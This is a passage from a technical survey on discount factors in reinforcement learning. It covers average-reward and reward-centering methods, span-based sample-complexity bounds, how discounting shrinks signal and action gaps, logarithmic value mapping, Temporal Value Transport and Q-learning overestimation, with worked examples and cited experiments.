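The values in the table match this. The agent spends half its time in each state, so always choosing A has an average value of (4.00 + 2.00)/2 = 3, which is 1.5/(1 − 0.5). Always choosing B has an average value of 4, which is 2/(1 − 0.5).

A policy's discounted value, averaged over the states it visits in the long run, equals its average reward multiplied by a number that depends only on the discount factor γ. Ranking policies by this averaged value is therefore the same as ranking them by average reward, whatever γ is. The same holds for other ways of discounting, as long as the weights on future rewards have a finite sum.

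### Why a greedy step still depends on the discount factor

It would be easy to conclude that discounted algorithms maximise the average reward at any γ. They don't, and another two-state task shows why. At home, the agent can stay and earn 1, or go away and earn nothing. From away it always returns home and earns 3. Staying has an average reward of 1 and going has 1.5. At γ = 0.4 the discounted values are:

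| Policy | Value from home | Value from away | Averaged over the policy's own visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1.67 | 3.67 | 1.67 |
| Go | 1.43 | 3.57 | 2.50 |

Going has a lower value than staying in both states, but a higher average value when the states are weighted by the time spent in each. This is because an agent that goes spends half its time away, where values are high, while an agent that stays spends no time there.

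Q-learning and similar methods improve the policy greedily, by comparing the values of actions within one state. This comparison leaves out how changing the policy changes the share of time the agent spends in each state, so for γ below 0.5 these methods learn to stay. The common policy-gradient update, which drops the outer γᵗ, leaves out the same effect. Naik and colleagues give the example of choosing between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 several steps later. There too, the greedy choice changes with γ even though the same policy always has the higher average reward.

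### Learning relative values

Average-reward methods remove γ from the greedy step itself. They subtract the average reward g from every reward and learn how much more or less than the average the agent will collect from each state. This relative value is the bias from the expansion of the discounted value, and it satisfies

v(s) = r − g + E[v(s′)]

In the home-and-away task, if the initial policy is to stay at home, g = 1. Away gives a reward of 3, which is 2 above the average, and returns the agent to home, so away is worth 2 more than home. Going from home gives a reward 1 below the average but leads to a state worth 2 more, so going is better than staying by 1. The greedy step therefore switches the policy to going. Under the new policy, g = 1.5 and away is worth 1.5 more than home. Going is still better than staying, by 0.5, so the policy no longer changes.

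An agent that doesn't know the task has to estimate g and the values together. After each action, a typical algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the error δ = r − g + max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a), where q is the relative value of an action and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state.
2. It adds a small multiple of δ to q(s, a).
3. It adds a smaller or larger multiple of δ to its estimate of g.

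According to Naik and colleagues, Anton Schwartz proposed the first reinforcement-learning algorithm of this kind, R-learning, in 1993. In 1994 Sridhar Mahadevan compared it with Q-learning on a simulated robot that pushes boxes. Q-learning did better even when he scored both on undiscounted reward, and R-learning's results depended strongly on how the agent explored.

### Reward centering

Another option is to subtract the average reward from each reward and keep the discount factor. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why with three states in a loop, where one step gives a reward of 3 and the other two give 0. The average reward is 1. At γ = 0.99, the discounted values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Only the differences between values matter for choosing actions, and the largest is about 2, so a 1% error in one estimate is about half that size. With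 the average reward subtracted, the values are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

Their main test was a queue in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs that give rewards of 1, 2, 4 or 8, depending on priority, with a limited number of servers free. Ordinary Q-learning learned values of about 268 at γ = 0.99 and 1,434 at γ = 0.999, while centred Q-learning learned values of about 0.4 and 0.5. The value of 268 implies an average reward of about 2.7 per step, which would put the values at γ = 0.999 near 2,700, so ordinary Q-learning had probably got only about halfway there by the end of training. Its performance got worse at high discount factors, while the centred version's kept improving as γ rose to 1.

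A running mean of the rewards estimates the average reward of the policy that collects the data, which may differ from the policy the agent is learning about. In one experiment, the policy being learned about earned 0.25 per step and the data-collecting policy earned about 0.5. An error of 0.25 in the average shifts every value by 0.25/(1 − γ), or 25 at γ = 0.99. Naik and colleagues therefore update the average with the error δ, as in the third step above, and this brought the estimate much closer to 0.25.

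Centering makes a γ close to 1 easier to learn with, but it doesn't correct the myopia caused by a low γ. It subtracts the same constant from every value, so the optimal policy for γ_train stays the same. In the home-and-away task, a centered agent with γ = 0.4 still stays at home.

The average-reward objective is unsuitable for episodic tasks. If an agent receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, the average reward is −1 under every policy. Subtracting it makes every centred reward zero, so all policies look equally good.

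### Larger tests

Wan and colleagues tested centering on 15 continuing tasks with simulated robots. They scored four algorithms by how much more reward per step they earned than a random policy. Without centering, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered the score in 53 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm, though some differences were within the noise. On the task where the humanoid was set upright after falls, the score dropped by 42% to 75%. Adding 100 to every reward, which doesn't change how policies rank, lowered the score in 59 of the 60 combinations.

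Centering completely removed the effect of the added constant and reduced the harm from a high γ. The next table shows the average improvement across all 15 tasks and across the 14 without Swimmer, a snake-like robot on which the gains were far larger than elsewhere.

| Algorithm | All 15 tasks | Without Swimmer |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51% | 28% |
| TD3 | 22% | 17% |
| SAC | 158% | 7% |
| PPO | 9% | 7% |

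The 158% figure for SAC thus comes almost entirely from one task. The comparison also favours centering somewhat, because Wan and colleagues reported the best setting for each version and tried more settings for the centred version. Even so, centering rarely made performance worse, and on six Atari games it improved DQN by 11% on average and SAC by 22%.

On the small tasks tested in 2024, agents with reward centering performed no worse as γ approached 1. On these larger tasks, performance still fell at high discount factors in many cases, though less sharply than without centering. Removing the large constant from the values therefore solves only part of the problem. Wan and colleagues did not test algorithms without a discount factor, so their results don't show whether those would do better.

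### Difficulties of the average-reward approach

Without discounting, updates are no longer contractions, so they don't necessarily shrink errors. If all estimates are too high by 1, they stay too high by 1. That error is harmless because it doesn't affect the ranking, but other errors can persist too. In the task that alternates between X and Y, suppose the estimate for X is 1 too high and the one for Y is 1 too low. A full update of both states swaps the errors, and the next one swaps them back. Smaller steps fix this example, but convergence is harder to prove in general. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) notes that the average-reward update isn't a contraction in any norm. It finds that earlier convergence proofs all have some restriction, such as assumptions that rule out a separate value for each state.

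Letting γ approach 1 in a guarantee for discounted learning does not give a useful guarantee for average reward. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) points out that, for policy-gradient methods, such bounds grow with up to the fifth power of the effective horizon. Converting a discounted loss to a loss per step divides the bound by the horizon only once, so it still goes to infinity.

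Average-reward methods also usually assume that the task is weakly communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. If a mistake can trap the agent forever, no algorithm that has to learn in a single run without resets can guarantee a good average reward. Wan and colleagues give the example of Hopper, a one-legged robot that can't get up after a fall.

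Learning can still be hard when the assumption holds. On three of the five robot tasks without resets, the agent could in principle always recover, but none of the four algorithms learned a reasonable policy in most runs. Randomly returning the robot to a starting position, with a probability of at most 1% per step, improved SAC's score on Swimmer roughly fifteenfold. All four algorithms use discounting, so the difficulty comes from continuing tasks in general rather than from the average-reward objective.

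A task can also lose the property when its designers add memory to it. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) train agents on logical conditions over infinite behaviour, using an automaton to track what has happened so far. Combining the automaton with the task can create states from which the agent can't return. They construct the rewards to prevent this, and report that their average-reward method reliably finds optimal policies without resets, where earlier methods fail. Part of this advantage comes from the construction rather than from the change to an average-reward objective.

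The average-reward criterion ignores early rewards. That suits a data centre, but it makes the criterion a poor substitute for the true objective when a robot is scored on its total reward over 1,000 steps. If staying put in the distracting chain earns 0.01 per step and the large reward is 2,000 steps away, the criterion favours walking to the large reward. Walking earns nothing in the first 1,000 steps, while staying earns 10.

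### Choosing a discount factor for an average-reward problem

Designers can also use discounting deliberately to find a policy with a high average reward. The γ they need depends on how accurate they want the result to be and on the span, which is the difference between the highest and lowest bias of the best policy over all states. The span measures how much total reward an agent can lose by starting in a bad state.

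The averaging identity gives a short proof. Assume that the best average, g*, is the same from every state. The policy that attains it has a discounted value of at least g*/(1 − γ) − span in every state, because its value differs from g*/(1 − γ) by the bias of that state minus a weighted average of the biases of later states. A policy π that is optimal for γ does at least as well in every state. Averaging π's values over the states that π visits therefore gives g(π)/(1 − γ) ≥ g*/(1 − γ) − span, or

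g* − g(π) ≤ (1 − γ) · span

The loss per step is at most the span divided by the effective horizon. In the home-and-away task, the span is 1.5, so at γ = 0.4 the bound is 0.9, and the actual loss is 0.5. In the 500-step distracting chain, the span is 500. To lose no more than 0.1 per step, the designers need a horizon of 5,000 steps, or γ = 0.9998, which agrees with the exact analysis.

Jin and Sidford introduced this kind of reduction in 2021 with a mixing time in place of the span, which is the time the slowest policy needs to forget its starting state. The mixing time is infinite if any policy moves in a strict cycle, while the span is always finite in a finite task. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, set

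γ = 1 − accuracy/(12 · span)

where the factor of 12 leaves room for errors in the estimated transitions. The agent samples every action in every state equally often, builds a model from the samples and solves it at this γ.

They also reduced the amount of data that the proof requires. General results for discounted problems need a number of samples per action proportional to

horizon³/(discounted accuracy)²

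A discounted accuracy of about the span is enough here, and the horizon is about span/accuracy, so the general results give a data requirement of span/accuracy³. But all discounted values share the large term g*/(1 − γ) and differ by only about the span, so the returns vary less by chance than the general results allow for. This replaces one factor of the horizon with the span and reduces the requirement to span/accuracy². For an accuracy of 0.01, that is a hundred times less data, ignoring constants and logarithms.

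Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, remove the superfluous logarithms and prove a matching lower bound. This settles the question up to constant factors for methods that fix the number of samples in advance. With n samples of each action in each state, their effective horizon is

√(n · span/ln(8·S·A/δ))

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and δ is the permitted probability of failure. It grows with √n, as the best horizon did in the error bound of Jiang and colleagues. So discounting isn't merely a convenience here: with the right γ, no method that samples in this way can need less data by more than a constant factor.

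The constants, which Zurek and Chen did not try to optimise, are far too large for the guarantee to be practical. For ten states, two actions, a span of 10 and δ = 0.05, a million samples per action give a horizon of about 1,100 steps. The loss is then guaranteed to be at most 7.2 per step, in a task where no reward exceeds 1. Lowering this bound to 0.1 takes about 5 billion samples per action.

*Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) extends the reduction to fixed data sets. The horizon must then grow at least in proportion to the amount of data, and making it longer than that worsens the guarantee by only a logarithmic factor. But the guarantee requires more than 300,000 observations of the right action in every state, so it doesn't contradict the experiments in which a lower γ helped with scarce data.

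In practice, designers rarely know the span. Zurek and Chen showed in 2024 that for any number of samples, there are two tasks, one with a span of 1 and the other with any chosen larger span, that can't be reliably distinguished using those samples. Later methods work without knowing the span by testing several discount factors, though this sometimes requires more data. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives methods for tasks whose transition probabilities may change after training, both for when the span is known and for when it isn't. Solving the estimated model for average reward without discounting doesn't require the span either. In the 2026 analysis, however, the amount of data this approach needs grows with the diameter, which is the longest expected time the agent needs to get from one state to another by the fastest route. The diameter is never smaller than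 the span and can be much larger.

If the agent can get trapped, the span no longer indicates a safe discount factor. Zurek and Chen describe a state with two actions. One leads to a reward of 0.5 per step forever. The other gives a reward of 1 per step for T steps on average, then no reward forever. The best policy has a span of zero, but with T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the second action is worth 91 and the first only 50, so the agent takes the second and ends up with an average reward of zero. It chooses correctly only when the effective horizon exceeds about T. For such tasks, the reduction has to use the sum of the span and the longest expected time before the agent settles into the states where it will remain.

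## Noise and the shrinking reward signal

A discount factor can make the wrong action optimal. Even when the best policy is the same at every γ, training can fail because discounting makes the difference in value between a good and a bad action too small for the agent to detect.

### One action and one delayed reward

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. The first brings a reward R exactly T steps later, and the second doesn't. After either choice, the agent also receives an independent random reward, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, at each of the T steps before R would arrive. The first action is better at every γ above zero.

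The signal is the difference that the action makes to the expected return, γᵀR. The noise is the standard deviation of a sampled return. Multiplying a random reward by γᵏ multiplies its variance by γ²ᵏ, so the variance of the return is

σ² · (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … + γ²⁽ᵀ⁻¹⁾)

The signal-to-noise ratio is γᵀR divided by the square root of this variance. For T = 1,000 without discounting, it is R/(σ√1000), or about 0.03 R/σ. At γ = 0.99, it is about 0.000006 R/σ. Discounting reduces the noise by a factor of 4.5 but the signal by a factor of 23,000. The noise shrinks much less because the noise from the first steps after the action is barely discounted.

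The ratio determines how much data the agent needs. If the agent tries each action n times and compares the average returns, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(2/n) times the noise. For the signal to be twice that error, n must be 8 divided by the square of the ratio. If R equals σ, the agent needs 8,000 trials of each action without discounting and 216 billion at γ = 0.99. If R is 100 times σ, the agent needs only one trial of each without discounting, but still needs 22 million at γ = 0.99.

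In this example, discounting never improves the signal-to-noise ratio. Dividing the signal and the noise by γᵀ gives the ratio as R / (σ√(γ⁻² + γ⁻⁴ + … + γ⁻²ᵀ)). Every term under the root shrinks as γ rises to 1, so the ratio increases.

The result changes if the random rewards continue for ever after R arrives. The variance is then σ²/(1 − γ²), and the ratio becomes

γᵀ · √(1 − γ²) · R/σ

At γ = 1 the noise is infinite and the ratio is zero, so some discounting is necessary. The square of the ratio is proportional to γ²ᵀ(1 − γ²), which is largest at γ² = T/(T + 1). For a delay of T = 1,000 steps, the best γ is about 0.9995, which gives an effective horizon of 2,000 steps, twice the delay. The table compares the two cases for T = 1,000 and R = σ.

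| γ | Ratio, noise stops at the reward | Trials of each action | Ratio, noise continues for ever | Trials of each action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0000061 | 216 billion | 0.0000061 | 216 billion |
| 0.995 | 0.00066 | 18 million | 0.00066 | 18 million |
| 0.999 | 0.0177 | 25,600 | 0.0164 | 29,600 |
| 0.9995 | 0.0241 | 13,800 | 0.0192 | 21,800 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0301 | 8,900 | 0.0128 | 48,900 |
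| 1 | 0.0316 | 8,000 | 0 | no number is enough |

With endless noise, a horizon five times too long roughly doubles the data the agent needs, while one twenty times too short multiplies it by ten million. A designer who is unsure of the delay should therefore favor a longer horizon, at least for this kind of noise. When the delay is only one step, the best γ is 0.71. This may partly explain why such short horizons did well on the random tasks of Jiang and colleagues, where an action's influence faded within a few steps.

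These figures apply to an agent that evaluates actions by the plain sampled return. Most algorithms reduce the noise, for example by subtracting a prediction of the return or by replacing the later rewards with a learned value. This can greatly reduce the data needed, but the signal still contains the factor γᵀ.

### Separating the causes of a bad policy

An agent may ignore a distant reward for several reasons, and the remedies differ. The discount factor may have changed which policy is optimal, as on the distracting chain at γ = 0.99. More data can't correct that, so the designers have to change γ or the rewards. If the optimal policy is unchanged but noise hides it, as in the example above, more data would eventually reveal it.

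The difference can also be smaller than the errors in the agent's stored values, and then more data may not help. An agent that receives 1 at every step has a value of 100 at γ = 0.99. Near 100, neighbouring numbers in the standard 32-bit format are about 0.0000076 apart. An extra reward of 1 that is 1,200 steps away adds only 0.0000058, so rounding can erase it. Neural networks usually have far larger errors, which can hide the effect of much nearer rewards.

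### Just above the Blackwell threshold

Just above the Blackwell threshold, the best policy is only slightly better than the next-best one. Denis measures this with the policy gap, the smallest difference in value, at a given state, between a policy and any other policy that acts differently there. On the 500-step chain with a distraction of 0.01, the policy gap in the first state is 0.10 at γ = 0.991 but 14.3 at γ = 0.995, so setting γ slightly further above the threshold makes the best policy much easier to identify.

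Denis tested delayed Q-learning on a similar task, in which the move away from the small reward has a random outcome. The algorithm collects many samples before it changes a value, and it is guaranteed, with a chosen probability, to find a policy within a chosen tolerance of the optimum. He ran it five times at each of two discount factors, both above the threshold.

| | Just above the threshold | Further above it |
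|---|---|---|
| γ_train | 0.84724541 | 0.85 |
| Tolerance | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Average number of samples | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10¹¹ |
| Policy gap at the small reward | 0.00046 | 0.0025 |
| Runs that found the right policy | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

In the first setting, the algorithm met its guarantee, since the wrong policy's discounted return was less than 0.001 below the optimum and the tolerance was 0.05. But the agent permanently gave up the large reward, which lowered its long-run average reward. A guarantee of near-optimal discounted return can therefore be of little use to designers who care about the average.

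The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the policy gap, because the second setting also had a looser tolerance and used about four times as many samples. The policy gap in that setting was also far below the tolerance, so the guarantee did not ensure success there either. Denis gives the distance between 0.85 and the threshold as about 0.015, but his other figures imply 0.00275, so the exact numbers in this unreviewed draft deserve little weight.

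### How action gaps shrink

Many algorithms compare actions one step at a time, so they depend on the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best action in a state. The action gap is often much smaller than the policy gap. On the chain at γ = 0.991, staying for one step and then walking lowers the value by only 0.0009, while staying forever lowers it by 0.10. The policy gap here is the action gap multiplied by the effective horizon of 111 steps.

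Lehnert, Laroche and van Seijen (2018), in *On Value Function Representation of Long Horizon Problems*, prove a limit on these gaps. Suppose rewards are never negative and the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. After the worst possible action, it can return to where it was and then act optimally. The bad action takes one step and the return takes at most D, so the agent keeps at least a fraction γᴰ⁺¹ of the original value. The difference between the best and the worst action therefore can't exceed

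(1 − γᴰ⁺¹) · V_max

where V_max is the highest value of any of these states. With D = 10 and V_max = 1, the limit is 0.69 at γ = 0.9, 0.10 at γ = 0.99 and 0.011 at γ = 0.999. A longer horizon makes a detour matter less, so it becomes harder to tell a detour from the direct route.

A corridor shows how the gap can shrink at both ends of the range. Let the exit give a reward of 1, discounted by γᵏ if the agent goes straight there. A step in the wrong direction delays the exit by two steps, so the gap is

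γᵏ − γᵏ⁺² = γᵏ(1 − γ²)

A reward of 1 received after k steps is worth γ^k − γ^(k+2) more than the same reward received two steps later. For k = 10, this difference is 0.0007 at γ = 0.5, 0.066 at γ = 0.9, 0.018 at γ = 0.99 and 0.002 at γ = 0.999. It is small at low γ because both rewards are heavily discounted, and small at high γ because the delay barely reduces the reward's value.

If the designers want to maximize the undiscounted total, the agent loses nothing by taking a short detour, because it still collects the same reward. The small gap at high γ is then harmless in itself, but an agent that can't tell forwards from backwards may wander for a long time before finding the exit, or run out of time.

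The gap does not always shrink to zero as γ approaches 1. Lehnert and colleagues give an example in which the agent chooses once between a reward and nothing, and the task is then effectively over. The agent can't undo that choice, so the gap equals the reward at every γ. Denis adds that their upper bound on the gap approaches zero only if every policy eventually stops collecting reward. When rewards recur forever, V_max grows with the effective horizon. For D = 10 and rewards of at most 1, the bound is 10.5 at γ = 0.99 and 10.9 at γ = 0.999, while the values can reach 100 and 1,000. The gap need not vanish in such tasks, but it becomes a smaller fraction of the values the agent has to learn.

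Lehnert and colleagues also tested whether long horizons are hard even without noise. They gave neural networks the correct optimal values for a task of collecting fruit on a grid. Values for long horizons were still harder to approximate, so the difficulty lay in representing them.

They link this to a measure of the complexity of the possible value functions, equal to half the largest reward times the effective horizon. Doubling every reward doubles this measure without making the choices any harder, so it mostly reflects the range of the values, and the fruit experiment is better evidence.

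### Gaps of very different sizes

*Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) tested and rejected the explanation that the corridor suggests, which is that low discount factors fail because they make action gaps too small.

The experiment used a chain of 50 states in which the agent receives a reward only at the two ends, and each move goes the wrong way with a fixed probability. Moving left is best in every state at every γ, so changing γ could not affect the result by changing the optimal policy. A policy scored 1 if it chose left in all 50 states and 0 otherwise. Training updated every state and action in turn, so the agent could not fail by never reaching the reward.

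The agent estimated values from features that each covered one, two, three or five neighbouring states. The features overlapped so that they could represent any set of values exactly. With one state per feature, which is equivalent to a table, the agent learned the right policy at every γ. With wider features, performance dropped sharply below a critical γ, which was higher the wider the features were. So low discount factors hurt performance only when neighbouring states shared parameters.

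Van Seijen and colleagues then tested two explanations. If the failure comes from gaps that are small in absolute terms, larger rewards should help, so they multiplied all rewards by 100. If it comes from gaps that are small relative to the values, raising all the values should hurt, so they added rewards that raised every value by exactly 100. Neither change made a significant difference.

The first result occurs because, in a linear method that starts from estimates of zero, multiplying the rewards by 100 also multiplies every later estimate by 100, so all comparisons stay the same. The test rules out the absolute size of the gaps as the cause here, but small gaps could still be harmful when a task also contains noise or rounding errors of a fixed size.

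They propose instead that the damage comes from the gap varying in size from state to state. In a version of the chain with no randomness and a reward only at the left end, the gap is multiplied by γ with every step away from the reward. At γ = 0.5, a state 40 steps further away has a gap about a trillion times smaller. At γ = 0.99, the gap is only about 1.5 times smaller.

Learning methods usually minimise the average squared error, which may give similar errors in all states. An error of 0.001 is harmless where the gap between action values is 0.75, but it obscures which action is better where the gap is a trillion times smaller. Van Seijen and colleagues offer this as a possible mechanism that needs further experiments.

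### Learning the logarithm of the value

The gaps become more equal if the agent learns the logarithm of each value. At a distance k from the reward, the two actions have values proportional to γᵏ and γᵏ⁺², so their logarithms differ by 2 · ln(1/γ) for every k. The gap no longer shrinks exponentially with distance, and the optimal policy does not change.

The full method has to deal with three complications:

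- The logarithm of zero is infinite, so the method adds a small constant γᵏ to each value first, where k is now a setting. Values much smaller than this constant remain indistinguishable. On the chain, k was 200.
- Averaging logarithms gives too low a value when outcomes are random. If a return is equally likely to be 1 or 0.01, its mean is 0.505, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.1. The method therefore first averages ordinary values with one step size and then moves the logarithm with another.
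- Negative numbers have no real logarithm. The agent learns one function for positive rewards and another for the size of negative ones, and subtracts the second from the first when it chooses an action.

Van Seijen and colleagues prove that a version of their method that stores a separate value for each state and action converges to the same values as ordinary Q-learning. The proof requires the first step size to shrink to zero, but their experiments kept it fixed.

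On the chain, the logarithmic method solved the problem at low discount factors, even with wide features. This supports their explanation, although the agent chose well even though the function for negative rewards still had gaps of very different sizes. They suggest that avoiding a penalty usually requires looking only a few steps ahead, so unequal gaps further away do little harm.

A method that makes learning possible at low discount factors is useful only if a low γ also suits the true objective. In one small grid task, for example, the agent has 12 steps to collect a large and a small object. The optimal policy at a high γ goes to the large object first and runs out of time for the small one, while the optimal policy at a low γ takes the small one on the way and collects both.

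For a larger test, they added the method to the standard deep Q-network (DQN) and ran it on 55 Atari games. They had tuned both versions on six of these games, where ordinary DQN did best at γ = 0.99 and the logarithmic version at 0.96, which shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to 25. The researchers report strong results at 0.96 across the 55 games, but doubt that a better match with the undiscounted score fully explains them. Discount factors of 0.5 and 0.1 brought no improvement on the six games. The Atari results show that a short horizon can work well with this method, but the chain provides stronger evidence for why it does.

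### A noisy stretch before the reward

The chain has no reward between its ends, but in many tasks an agent collects plenty of unrelated reward between an important action and its result. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) studies this case with three-phase tasks. In the first phase, the agent has to find something out or cause something to happen, for no immediate reward. In the second, it collects apples for 30 seconds, or 450 steps. In the third, it can earn a further reward if it acted well in the first.

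In one task, the agent searches two rooms for a coloured square, collects apples, and then has to pick the same colour from a line-up. At γ = 0.96, a reward of 10 points that comes 450 steps later is worth 0.0000001 points. At γ = 0.998, it is worth 4.1 points, but the noise from the apples is also discounted less.

When the apples were worth nothing, agents with γ close to 1 learned to look for the square. When each apple was worth one point, an agent with γ = 0.998 still learned to do so, but more slowly. When each was worth five points, the apple reward had a variance of 630 (a standard deviation of about 25 points), and none of the ordinary agents learned to search. Some did slightly better than chance in the line-up because they had happened to see the square.

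In my single-choice formula, if seeing the square raises the expected reward from 2.5 to 10, about 90 trials of each choice would be enough to reveal the difference despite noise of 25 points. But the agent has no single "search" action. It has to learn a series of small movements from camera images, and most of these movements hardly change the chance of seeing the square.

Hung and colleagues derive a similar ratio for the whole policy-gradient update, using the square of the signal divided by the variance. Without discounting, it is approximately

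(size of the expected update)² / (apple variance × C + variance without apples)

where C does not depend on the rewards. Once the apple variance dominates, doubling it halves the ratio, and the agent needs twice as many episodes to make up for it.

In a more direct test, the agent has to pick up a key in the first phase to open a door in the third. With γ = 1 and little variation in the apple reward, even an agent with an ordinary recurrent network learned to take the key. As Hung and colleagues increased the variation, performance got steadily worse. Discounting played no part in these failures, so raising γ to 1 does not by itself solve the problem of distant rewards.

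### Carrying value back to an earlier moment

Their remedy, Temporal Value Transport, keeps the discount factor but lets value skip the noisy stretch. The agent stores what it experiences in a memory and learns to consult that memory when it predicts future reward. In front of the door, for example, it helps to recall whether the agent picked up the key. The algorithm then works in three steps:

1. It looks for moments at which the agent reads strongly from memory.
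2. It finds the earlier moments that the agent recalled, and ignores any within the last 1/(1 − γ) steps, which ordinary discounting already covers.
3. It adds a share of the later predicted value to the reward at those earlier moments, as if the agent had received it there.

The agent now gets an artificial reward for picking up the key, without the apples in between. In the first phase, the variance of the return it learned from was almost a hundred times lower than that of the undiscounted return. It learned both the colour task and the key task with the five-point apples, and still learned the colour task when the apple phase lasted 60 seconds. It also solved a task that had two noisy stretches and required a key to see the square it later had to recognise.

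The agent has to pick up the key by accident a few times before its memory can link the key to the door. The method can also link unrelated events, which adds false rewards and can bias the policy. On a set of standard tasks without long delays, the agent with value transport generally performed as well as the same agent without it, but did slightly worse on one task. Hung and colleagues call the algorithm heuristic and do not prove that the altered rewards preserve the best policy.

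### Errors that a high discount factor compounds

The noise described so far averages out with enough samples. But Q-learning can turn such errors into a systematic bias, because it updates each value using the highest estimate in the next state. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a high γ makes this bias worse.

Suppose n actions have the same true value, and the estimate of each is off by a random amount between −e and e. The errors are zero on average, but the agent picks the highest estimate, which is usually too high. If the errors are independent and uniformly distributed, the highest estimate exceeds the true value on average by

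c = e · (n − 1)/(n + 1)

With five actions and e = 0.1, that is 0.067. The effect is largest when the actions are about equally good, as in navigation, and disappears when one action is better than the others by more than the errors can offset.

The overestimate then passes from state to state. Take a task in which only reaching the goal brings a reward, of 1. If a state has an estimated value of v, the state before it gets γ(v + c). Far from the goal, the estimates settle at γc/(1 − γ). For c = 0.067, this is 0.6 at γ = 0.9 and 6.6 at γ = 0.99, although no true value exceeds 1. Once the limit is above 1, states far away look better than those next to the goal, and the agent has no reason to approach it. This happens when

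γ > 1/(1 + c)

or above about 0.94 in the example.

A low γ makes the true values of neighbouring states far from the goal so close that a single overestimate can reverse their order. Thrun and Schwartz calculate which discount factors avoid this. With five actions, a path of ten steps and e = 0.05, γ has to lie between about 0.80 and 0.95. For 13 steps or more, no discount factor satisfies their condition. For a path of 60 steps, no discount factor satisfies it unless the errors stay below 0.0094. These calculations assume the largest possible overestimate, so the limits may be looser in real tasks.

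They compared several function approximators on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The most successful one predicted values from stored examples, but even it failed completely at γ = 0.98. Some of the others learned values that exceeded their targets by 10 or more, in a task where no correct value can exceed 1. Both observations fit the theory, although the robot task did not meet all of the theory's assumptions.

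Thrun and Schwartz suggest replacing the discount with a fixed penalty for every step. In the corridor, with a penalty of 1 per step and no discounting, a step in the wrong direction lowers the return by 2 at any distance from the exit. They did not test this change, and it still requires accurate values. In a corridor of 1,000 steps, the values span a range of about 1,000, so an error of 1% of that range is about five times the difference between a right and a wrong step.

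## Experiments with neural networks on games and control tasks

Researchers who train neural networks often choose the discount factor by training the same algorithm at several values of γ_train and comparing the undiscounted scores. Such a sweep shows which value scored best but not why, because changing γ_train alters several things at once.

For a robot that earns 1 per step for 1,000 steps, raising γ from 0.99 to 1 removes the bias against late rewards but adds noise. It also raises the value of the starting state from 100 to 1,000, so the critic makes larger updates, and a learning rate that suited the lower γ may be too high. The critic must also learn a different function of the state, which may need different features in its hidden layers. The score can therefore fall even when the higher γ makes a better policy optimal.

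### Separate discount factors for the policy and the critic

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They trained PPO on six simulated-robot tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps and scored it on total reward. To match the undiscounted objective, they left out the weight γᵗ on each policy update. They gave the critic a discount factor of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 or 1. They tuned the learning rates separately for every setting and task, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the differences, and ran each combination 30 times.

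The best discount factor for the critic was always below 1, and a value of 1 usually lowered the score, although 1 is the only value without bias.

Noise was part of the reason. The critic in Zhang and colleagues' standard version of PPO learns from nearly complete sampled returns, which at γ = 1 include the randomness of the rest of the run at full weight. They replaced these returns with one-step targets, each the next reward plus the critic's own estimate for the next state, and at γ = 1 this improved the score on four of the six tasks. But with one-step targets, a critic discount below 1 still worked better than γ = 1, although these targets contain much less noise for the discount to suppress.

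They then reduced the noise further by giving the critic extra samples. From each state, they reset the simulator, tried several more actions and averaged the resulting targets. If the critic's value estimates were accurate, this averaging could only help. The extra samples did almost no harm at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 1 they significantly lowered performance on four of the six tasks. The averages rely on the critic's estimates for states it was never trained on, so the drop suggests that a critic with γ = 1 generalises worse to new states.

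### Variance or representation

A discount factor of 0.99 shortens the critic's horizon and also multiplies the variance of the next state's estimated value by 0.99², or 0.98. To change the horizon without this multiplier, Zhang and colleagues used a critic that predicts the plain total of the next H rewards. It learns a chain of predictions, each built on the one before:

v¹(s) ← r

vⁱ(s) ← r + vⁱ⁻¹(s′), for i from 2 to H

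The critic had two versions. One network had H outputs, one for each prediction in the chain, on top of shared hidden layers. The other always had 1,024 outputs, and the policy used only the output for horizon H. The best H was usually below 1,024 with the first network, but 1,024 was almost always among the best choices with the second.

The difference suggests that short horizons help by making the hidden layers easier to train. In the second network, the hidden layers are trained for all 1,024 horizons whichever output the policy uses, so choosing a short horizon can't make their training easier. If short horizons helped mainly by making the policy's updates less noisy, they should have helped in the second network too.

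Having 1,024 outputs seems to hurt performance little. At H = 1,024 the agent did about as well as one with a single-output critic and γ = 1, which learns the same function because no run exceeds 1,000 steps. The evidence is still indirect, since the quality of the hidden layers is inferred from the score. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and long horizons might be less difficult for larger ones.

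A simulation without sampling noise supports the same explanation. Zhang and colleagues described each state of a simple process with 100 states and random rewards by 30 random features, with some states sharing nearly the same description. They calculated how closely the best weighted sum of the features could match the true values. Averaged over 10,000 random draws, the relative error grew with γ. This suggests that suitable features are rarer for long horizons, though a trained network doesn't pick its features at random. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the difficulty always rises with γ.

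### When the discounted return is the goal

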